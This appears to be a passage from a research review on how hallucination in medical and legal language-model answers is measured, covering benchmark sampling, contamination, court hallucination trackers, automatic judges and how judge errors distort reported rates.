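Under the proposal, markers would first record the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. For each claim that could affect what the user does, they would then label the support as direct, inferred, partial, contradicted, absent, out of scope or legally unsettled. In the appeal example, the score would reflect that the cited rule supports a narrower claim about ordinary civil cases.

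Markers would also judge whether the model chose the right kind of response, which might be to answer in full, give a narrower answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. A refusal would lose credit if the model could have given a useful partial answer, such as explaining that the deadline depends on who the opponent is. Most hallucination rates don't penalise such a refusal. A model that stated an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for its choice of response. Errors about deadlines, custody or immigration status would count more than errors in background information.

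So far the only evidence for the proposal is a demonstration. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six test questions and three answers to each by hand, which gave them 42 pairs of a claim and a cited authority to label. They designed the default answers to cite real sources on the right topic and still fail, so the results can't show how often real models make such errors. The demonstration does show that graders can judge whether a cited source justifies a claim, not just whether the source exists.

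One objection is that lawyers often disagree about what an authority supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have markers record the disagreement and give a model credit for telling the user that the law is unsettled. Another objection is the amount of expert work required, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first test of 250 questions. They also say their case would weaken if scores based on warrant rarely led to different conclusions about models than existing tests do. Finding out would require applying the method to answers from real systems, which they describe as the next step.

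## Why is it hard to build a test set that represents medical and legal work?

To estimate how often a model errs in ordinary medical or legal work, a tester needs a random sample of the tasks people give it. The companies that run the models hold the best records of these tasks, and outsiders rarely see those records. Outside testers therefore have to find or write their own questions, and their choices can make the published error rate much higher or lower than the one doctors and lawyers would experience.

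### A list of real tasks

Few tests of any kind use a random sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set of tasks for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. About 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% relied on it in part.

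A random sample doesn't have to be large. If a model errs on 10% of a hospital's queries, a random sample of 400 queries gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Ten thousand exam questions would give a margin of about half a point, but only for the error rate on exams.

The sample also has to be drawn from the questions that doctors and lawyers actually ask. Dahl and colleagues drew federal court cases at random, but lawyers ask about some cases more often than others. *First, do NOHARM* came closer to real work by starting from written requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Those requests all came from Stanford, though, and they exclude every question a doctor felt able to answer without a specialist. Running a test again won't expose a gap like this. A benchmark can give the same score every time while covering too little of its subject (*EvalSafetyGap*,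 2026).

### Confidential records and paid databases

Most real tasks in these fields involve a patient's history or a client's file. Demir notes that many law firms cannot send client material to outside services, so they cannot test most leading models on their own work. Hospitals share some records with researchers, usually under restrictions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), who assembled the 30 open medical tests in *Medmarks*, say that an earlier collection, MedHELM, relies so heavily on proprietary data that other researchers cannot repeat its tests.

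American court opinions are in the public domain but can be expensive to read. According to Liu and colleagues, the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but incomplete. When the team tested whether AI systems could spot false citations, 132 of the genuine ones were missing from CourtListener's lookup service. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 66% of those 132 as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

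A tester who used only free sources could make the same mistake when writing the answer key. Tests built from free databases may also include too many well-known cases, on which models tend to be most accurate, and so undercount errors. This is less of a problem in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001.

Vendors also control access to their products, as the Stanford team found with Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters tested that tool on real research questions but did not publish the questions.

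### What testers use instead

About 60% of studies of medical language models use public tests based on medical exams, and the other 40% use hospital data, according to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). Bean and colleagues use a mathematics exam to show how exam scores can mislead. Examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle harder ones. Similarly, medical exam questions usually include the important symptoms and leave out most of the irrelevant ones, so exam scores probably understate the errors a model would make with a real patient's record.

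Scores also vary greatly between sets of exam-style questions. Warner and colleagues tested models ranging from very small to leading ones. The models averaged 78% on MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, which tests expert-level clinical reasoning.

Another substitute is to have a model write the questions. GPT-5-mini wrote those in the medical part of HalluHard from published guidelines. Each question then has an identifiable source, but few are likely to cover situations that guidelines don't address, such as a patient whose two illnesses call for conflicting treatments. Leaving out such situations makes the test easier, while asking for the contents of particular documents makes it harder for a model without search, so it isn't clear whether the published hallucination rate is too high or too low.

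Adversarial questions contain a trap, and the tester decides how many traps to set. Every patient case in Omar and colleagues' test included an invented detail. In Demir's version of CaseHOLD, 31% of the questions had no correct holding among the options, and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding on about 18% of all questions. It did so on 37.8% of the questions with no correct holding and about 10% of the others. If only 5% of the questions had lacked a correct holding, its overall rate would have been about 11%:

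0.05 × 37.8% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 11.4%

Testers also raise the error rate when they keep only the questions that models fail, as Zhou and colleagues did for LexAgentHallu, their test of legal agents. This filtering is useful because a test can't show which leading model is better if they all get nearly full marks. Warner and colleagues say that models have mostly reached that level on MultiMedQA, an older collection of medical questions.

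A researcher can also plant errors in genuine documents, as Liu and colleagues did for LePhantomCite, their test of citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI to write, and altered half of them by inventing citations, attaching the wrong name to a case, changing page numbers, replacing words in quotations with synonyms, or misstating what a case held. They then added 300 model-written holdings. About 25% of the citations in the finished test are faulty, compared with 6.57% of those GPT-5.1 wrote in their drafting experiment.

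The higher share of errors can make a checking tool look more useful than it is. Suppose a tool catches 80% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 25% of citations are faulty, about 73% of its warnings are correct. If 6.57% are faulty, only about 36% of its warnings are correct, and a court clerk would spend most of the time checking citations that are sound.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Liu and colleagues created nonexistent citations by giving them implausible volume or page numbers, whereas models usually invent plausible ones. They caution that their results may not fully apply to real filings.

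### Disputed, outdated and leaked answers

Even a perfect sample of questions needs correct answers, and experts often disagree about those. The specialists in Zhai and colleagues' myeloma study seldom flagged the same answers, and the annotators in Kim and colleagues' audit often disagreed about the type of hallucination they had found.

Some questions have no single right answer, a point Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) make in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. The law settles who can register to vote in Arizona, but a doctor who hears about a patient's joint pain may be considering several diagnoses until test results arrive.

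For their own case study, they wrote 64 questions about medicine and voting, collected reference answers from a doctor and a political consultant, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the same questions. An automatic system then scored all the answers for signs of hallucination. On the medical questions, the doctor got a worse overall score than GPT-3.5. The system penalised answers that were dense with factual claims, and the doctor's were about three times as dense as the model's. It also checked for references to evidence, and the doctor gave none. When asked what source he would cite if he had to, he said "med school". The study had only one doctor and a few dozen questions, so it can't show how doctors in general would score, but it shows that a scoring system can penalise the expert whose answers are used as the reference.

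Correct answers also go out of date. An answer key from early 2022 that gave "undue burden" as the standard for abortion restrictions would have been wrong within months. CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so keeping a legal answer key current may require a commercial service. CaseHOLD avoids the problem because its questions are about how a court described an earlier case in a particular passage, and that description never changes. But it doesn't test whether a model would recognise that a later court had overruled the earlier case.

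Legal answers also vary by place. One of Norman and colleagues' questions asks whether a voter needs identification in Arizona. A real user might not mention the state, and the best reply would then be to ask which one.

Some answer keys contain errors from the start. Liu and colleagues chose appeal briefs for LePhantomCite because they expected high-quality citations, but an AI checker found more than ten typing errors that the original lawyers had missed. Unless the researchers correct the key, a tool that correctly flags one of those errors loses marks. Warner and colleagues found a related problem in medicine, where some newer models used as markers could correct poor reference answers.

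Finally, public test questions can end up in training data, which testers call contamination. It is hard to measure in law because the court opinions used in tests also belong in a legal model's training data. CaseHOLD's questions come from public opinions decided before 2021. When Demir gave the strongest models only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, they picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one time in five for guessing.

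That could mean the models had memorised the test or had learned a good deal of case law. Demir then restored the passages but removed case names and citations, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The models could therefore do most of the task without recognising the case from its name, but they may still have seen the passages during training.

### Who is asking?

Lawyers pick out the relevant facts and identify the legal issue before they put a question to a model. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions prepared in this way. Such tests measure how well a model can do with expert help, but many people have none. According to figures Lou and Shin cite, about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

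A tenant facing eviction might write three paragraphs about a rude landlord and mention the date of the notice at the end, or not at all. Federal judges and court clerks surveyed in 2011 described similar problems in documents from people without lawyers, including missing information and important facts buried in long narratives. In an experiment with a mock online court, members of the public and trained lawyers wrote claims based on the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who wrote each claim, rated the public's claims lower overall, with exceptions in both groups.

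Lou and Shin tested how typing errors and irrelevant text affect models, using 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. They added typing errors to some versions of the questions, as often as every second word. In others, they put sentences about beautiful scenery around the question or scattered them through it. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini generally fell, and their ranking changed.

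This is weak evidence about today's models or real users. All three models are small and old, and 100 questions give a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Few people make a typing error in every second word, and the sample question in the paper concerns property in a Swiss canton, not an American eviction. The experiment also kept every relevant fact in the questions. A missing fact would probably cause more errors, because the model can't recover it from the text. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point and draw no firm conclusions from it.

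Patients have similar difficulties. Norman and colleagues note that they often judge their own condition poorly, have several illnesses at once, and adjust their answers to make a good impression. Yet one of the team's medical questions reads "I have ulcerative colitis. Will mesalamine help control it?" This patient already has a diagnosis and the name of a drug, while many people could only describe a pain. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources and involved the doctor only in the answers.

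Some medical tests do start from the patient's side. Most of HealthBench consists of conversations with patients, and AgentClinic, one of the tests in Medmarks, requires a model to work through several turns with incomplete information.

### What courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of hallucinations that have reached courts. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the list in April 2025 after finding little data on the subject. It had 2,203 entries in October 2026, according to Demir, and 2,334 by late November. About 42% of the October entries involved misgrounded claims, and the true share may be higher because such claims are harder to catch than invented cases.

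Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts court matters rather than individual errors. It includes a matter mainly when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that led to the $5,000 fine, counts as one matter, although its entry records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) tries to turn the count into a rate. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, divides about 955 American entries by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023 to get about 0.002%. It acknowledges that courts miss some hallucinations and that many of the 40 million cases involved no AI. The table uses made-up values for these two unknowns to show how much they could change the rate.

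| Cases with AI-drafted filings | Share of affected cases that courts catch | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 million | 100% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 5% (2 million) | 100% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 5% (2 million) | 10% | 1 in 210 |

Even the correct values would not give the model's error rate, because careful users remove errors before they file. If lawyers removed every invented case before filing, a model could invent one in half of its drafts and never appear on the list.

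The same problem affects comparisons between tools and between users. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases from the list in which a lawyer was responsible. The AI tool is known in only 34 of them. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those and Westlaw's tools in six, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with each, so the counts don't show that Westlaw is three times as reliable. Solo and small practices made up 90% of the law firms involved, but such practices also dominate the American legal profession.

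People without lawyers were responsible for 160 of the 274 American cases that Pfefferkorn counted, or 58%. The barrister Matthew Lee puts their share at 64% in his British list, which also includes suspected and disputed cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Unrepresented people appear in so many court cases that they could account for most of the entries without being more error-prone than lawyers.

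It is also hard to tell whether the problem is shrinking. Robert reports that Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in early 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while hallucinations fell, the rate per filing fell faster than the count.

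However, recent counts tend to be incomplete. The list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026, its count of decisions from before 2026 had grown by almost a third to 939, according to Demir's figures. Similar late additions could erase much of the decline between the first and third quarters of 2026.

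### How to build better test sets

Norman and colleagues want hallucination tests to be open, repeatable and designed with experts from the start. They estimate that medical or legal experts cost several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that this expense is small compared with the cost of training a model and that other teams can reuse the work for years. An open test may not stay useful for that long, because models can learn its answers well before the law or medicine changes.

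Relying on experts alone also wouldn't satisfy Lou and Shin, who object that experts have already tidied up the questions. The two proposals are compatible if real users supply the questions and experts supply the answers. A tester could also give a model the same problem twice, once in a client's words and once in a lawyer's, and publish the difference between the two error rates.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* proposes that each medical test state what its scores are supposed to predict, and that hospitals check this against their own data. For example, if a test's makers say that higher-scoring models write safer discharge summaries, a hospital could have several models summarise past admissions, ask doctors to rate the summaries for safety, and see whether the doctors' ranking of the models matches the test's. Patient records need not leave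 the hospital if the models run on its own computers, or if its vendor contracts allow such use.

Publishing a test lets other people repeat it and correct its answers, but it also lets developers train on the questions. Keeping it private reduces that risk, but then outsiders have to trust the tester. Even when the test is private, developers can learn from the scores. Norman and colleagues describe a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the scoring system, more than all the other entrants combined.

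Luck alone can produce a good score after that many attempts. If 200 models each had a true error rate of 10% and their results varied independently, the lowest error rate measured on a private test of 1,000 questions would be about 7.4% on average. A developer who published only that result would appear to have cut errors by a quarter. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by using fresh questions for the final score.

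A test can also be partly open. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends withholding some questions, searching common training collections for the rest, and adding canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help developers find a test in their training data and remove it. The withheld questions also help detect leaks. If a model does much better on the published questions, and both sets are equally hard, the published ones were probably in its training data. In AA-Omniscience, models scored almost the same on both sets.

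## Can automatic judges mark medical and legal answers reliably?

Most large hallucination tests use software to mark answers. These automatic judges do well when they are given the right document and the error is obvious, but much worse when they have to find the document themselves or rely on memory. If few claims are false, a judge that is right nine times in ten can report nearly three times the true error rate.

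### Three ways to mark answers

The automatic judge that takes the least computing power is a trained detector, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score how well a source supports a text. The open version of Vectara's HHEM, for example, has only about 110 million parameters. A detector needs the source and training examples that resemble the text it will mark, but medical and legal texts often differ from the examples it was trained on. A detector trained mostly on news may not have learned that "MI" in a cardiology note usually means a heart attack, or that a court that vacates a judgment cancels it.

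A judge model can instead compare each answer with a reference answer, as in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. This works well for a date or a dose, but it fails when the reference is out of date or when several answers are acceptable. Warner and colleagues use judge models for open-ended medical questions because older software, which counted shared words, rejected correct answers that used a synonym or an abbreviation. Nearly all of these tests use two judges to limit the bias of either. Even multiple-choice marking can go wrong, as in early runs when the team's software marked some models wrong for ignoring the formatting instructions, although they had chosen the right option.

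LongFact and HalluHard use the third method, which is to split an answer into claims and have a judge search for evidence on each one. This method needs no answer key, but it can fail when the judge can't access the evidence, for example because it is behind a paywall.

### Agreement with people on general summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested hallucination detectors on summaries by ten models from Vectara's first leaderboard. It used articles whose summaries five popular detectors had disagreed about, and 11 annotators marked 660 summaries. They sorted additions to the source into unwanted hallucinations, which are false or unsupported; benign ones, which are missing from the source but true and acceptable to a reader; and questionable ones, which could be either.

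The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flagged and the share of sound summaries that it passed. Random guessing gets 50%. The best of the 12 detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, got 57.7%, and the open version of HHEM got 51.4%. These scores are much lower than they would be on ordinary summaries, because the researchers picked hard cases and used some of the same detectors to pick them.

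Vectara's later paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, made the test clearer by leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. On this version, the best existing method reached 68.8%. Across four datasets, no existing method averaged more than 78%.

The paper's own method, FaithJudge, reached 84.0% on FaithBench. Before a judge model assesses a summary, FaithJudge gives the model nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on what is wrong in each. The table shows how often FaithJudge flagged each kind of summary with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge.

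| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

FaithJudge flagged benign additions about three times as often as summaries with no hallucination. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. A summary of a news story about metformin can safely add that it is a diabetes drug, but if a patient's record lists metformin, adding that the patient has diabetes could be wrong, because doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. A judge would need medical knowledge to tell these additions apart.

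Whether benign additions count as hallucinations also affects rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, but tied for seventh when they counted every kind.

Among ten models, Vectara's HHEM leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order from the human annotators. FaithJudge reversed only six. As judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first and itself second, while o3-mini ranked Gemini first, so the judges tested for the paper did not simply favour their own output.

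FaithJudge requires people to first annotate several summaries of every source. This is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but not for a hospital that receives new records every day.

The human labels are also imperfect because annotators disagree with each other, and an automatic judge can't be expected to match people closely on the cases where they do. After discussion, Bao and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.75 (where 1 is perfect) on whether a summary was sound or contained an unwanted hallucination, but only 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable cases. Before discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

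### Medical answers

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot false medical answers. It took 10,000 questions and their correct answers from PubMedQA, which is based on research abstracts, and used a Qwen2.5 model to write a false answer to each question. Three smaller models then compared each false answer with the correct one. If all three picked the false answer as more accurate, *MedHallu* classed it as hard.

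The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that the judge flags). Judges marked the answers first without the relevant research text and then with it.

| Judge | All items, from memory | Hard items, from memory | All items, with source | Hard items, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
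| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.619 | 0.483 | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.446 | 0.841 | 0.761 |
| Average of four medical models | 0.522 | 0.449 | 0.660 | 0.620 |

Every general model did better with the source, and GPT-4o did better on hard items with it than on all items without it. The four medical models gained less on average, and one got worse. GPT-4o mini's low score on hard items is partly due to how they were selected, since an item counted as hard only if three models, including GPT-4o mini, got it wrong.

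F1 can be misleading. If half of the answers are false, a judge that flags every answer as false scores 0.667 without distinguishing true answers from false ones. GPT-4o scores lower, at 0.625, on hard items.

MedHallu also defines hallucination broadly. Its examples include the reply "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat, which is incomplete but true. About 76% of the answers it counts as false are classed as misinterpretations of the question. The example for that category is a true reply about what vitamin C does in the body, when the question was whether high doses help patients with sepsis survive. Some of the judges' failures may therefore come from accepting true statements that don't answer the question, rather than from accepting false ones. One small Qwen model caught 54% of incomplete answers and 76.6% of those with fabricated evidence,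 although the fabricated ones made up only 0.5% of the dataset.

Letting judges reply "not sure" raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 0.795, but the model then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers, so people would have to mark the other two-thirds by hand.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models would probably do better. Warner and colleagues included MedHallu in the 30 tests they ran in 2026, but their overall ranking combines it with other tests, so it can't show how much judges have improved at this task.

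A trained detector can fail completely in a new field. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) describes one trained on 21,000 general examples. Its F1 score was 0.915 on similar material but 0.517 on biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, where it flagged nearly every claim and had an accuracy of 34.9%. A detector that flagged all 106 claims in the test would get the same F1 score and accuracy if 37 were false.

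The change from general to biomedical subjects may not explain the detector's whole drop in score. ChatGPT had written the false answers in the general test, and the detector could spot most of them without seeing the sources. When the researchers removed the sources from that test's question-answering items, the detector's F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The biomedical test had no such easy clues, so the detector might also have struggled with carefully written general claims.

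Chundru and Biswas then trained PubMedBERT, a model already trained on biomedical papers, on 484 of the biomedical examples. Its accuracy was 76.4%, while a judge that passed every claim would have scored about 65%. With only 106 test claims, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Chundru and Biswas did not test legal text.

### Legal citations and claims

Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts in LePhantomCite. Each system had to list everything wrong with the citations in each excerpt. Five models worked in a framework that let them search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and keep a record of what they had verified. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the model Opus 4.8.

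| Result | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations caught | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case names caught | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content caught | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page references caught | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| All errors caught (recall) | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
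| F1 score | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with tools caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Without tools, it caught only 58.2% of errors, and a slightly larger share of its warnings were false. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer who plans to check every warning might prefer GPT-5, but a tester could not publish an error rate based on either system's raw count of warnings.

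Five of the six systems did worst on page references, mainly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A more capable model with the same access would have the same problem. A wrong page number usually does less harm than a misstated holding. GPT-5 missed about one in six pieces of misstated content, and Claude Code missed one in three.

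Claude Code wrongly flagged 14 of the 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener's lookup service, while GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which let it check the content but not the citation number.

Of the errors that GPT-5 missed, 36.7% were missed because it reached the limit of 30 steps before verifying the citation. It sometimes wasted steps by repeating a failed search. The excerpts had a median of two case citations, while the longest brief collected had more than 1,000, so checking a whole brief would be much harder.

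Automatic judges do far better when they are given the right case. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a test built from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. It contains 3,396 short claims of the kind that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case decided. A language model wrote claims that each decision supported, then altered them to produce claims that the decision contradicted or that contained information not found in it. Seven judge models received the full decision with each claim and had to classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not found in the decision.

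Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Gemini model may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz had used it to extract the sample claims that guided the writing of the test. Across all seven judges, the errors were uneven:

| Claim | Judged supported | Judged contradicted | Judged absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the decision | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
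| Contradicted by the decision | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Absent from the decision | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The automatic judges were more than three times as likely to accept a claim that the court's decision didn't address as one that it contradicted. A single conflicting passage is enough to show a contradiction, but a judge has to check the whole document to establish that something is missing. The hardest claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cited. The automatic judges classified 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. The automatic judges also had some trouble with claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, classifying 86% correctly. Confusing the two views matters in law because a dissent doesn't bind later courts.

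Legal knowledge sometimes led the automatic judges to the wrong answer. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section number of the traffic law, but most of the automatic judges that failed on this kind of claim seem to have used legal knowledge of what the section covered. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error because the decision doesn't contain the description. Many lawyers would accept it, much as readers accept the benign additions in FaithBench.

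Combining judges might catch some of these errors, since only eight of PARCEL's claims were misjudged by all seven. But on FaithBench, a majority vote of several models did slightly worse than o3-mini alone.

The PARCEL and LePhantomCite results aren't directly comparable because the models and errors differ. But along with the gains from sources in MedHallu, they suggest that finding the evidence is often harder for a judge than reading it.

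### How marking errors change a published rate

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and 500 of them (5%) are false. The judge catches 85% of the false claims, or 425, and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 true ones, or 950. It flags 1,375 claims in total and reports an error rate of 13.75%:

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.1375

About 69% of the flagged claims are true, because true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1.

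Someone who knows how often the judge is wrong can work backwards. If *r* is the reported rate, *c* the share of false claims that the judge catches and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then:

true rate = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.1375 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

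The same judge would distort other error rates differently:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.75% |
| 5% | 13.75% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |

This judge overstates true rates below 40% and understates those above it. If the true rate is 1% on a general test and 20% on a legal test, the judge will report 10.75% and 25%, reducing a twentyfold difference to a little more than twofold.

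A judge can also create a false gap in error rates between fields. Suppose a model makes false claims 5% of the time in both general and medical answers, and the judge catches 85% of them in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of true general claims but 10% of true medical ones, the reported rates will be 6.15% for general answers and 13.75% for medical ones. The medical rate is then more than twice the general one, even though the model is equally reliable in both fields. Chundru and Biswas's detector is an extreme case, since it flagged nearly all the true biomedical claims.

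The correction therefore works only if *c* and *f* come from the same kind of text as the test. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of sound summaries on FaithBench, which consists of hard cases. On Vectara's first dataset, HHEM flagged only 0.7% of the best model's summaries, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far below 13%. Using 13% as *f* for those summaries would produce a negative error rate.

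Small mistakes in *f* matter most when errors are rare. With a reported rate of 13.75%, an *f* of 7% gives a true rate of about 8.7%, while an *f* of 13% gives about 1%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within three percentage points, people would have to mark about 400 true claims by hand. The formula becomes unstable when *c* and *f* are close together, and it can't be used when they are equal, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information.

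A judge's overall rate of agreement with people isn't enough to make the correction. If 5% of claims are false, a judge that passes every claim agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the false ones. The checks on HalluHard's judge mostly reported overall agreement and didn't cover medical claims, so HalluHard's medical error rates can't be corrected this way.
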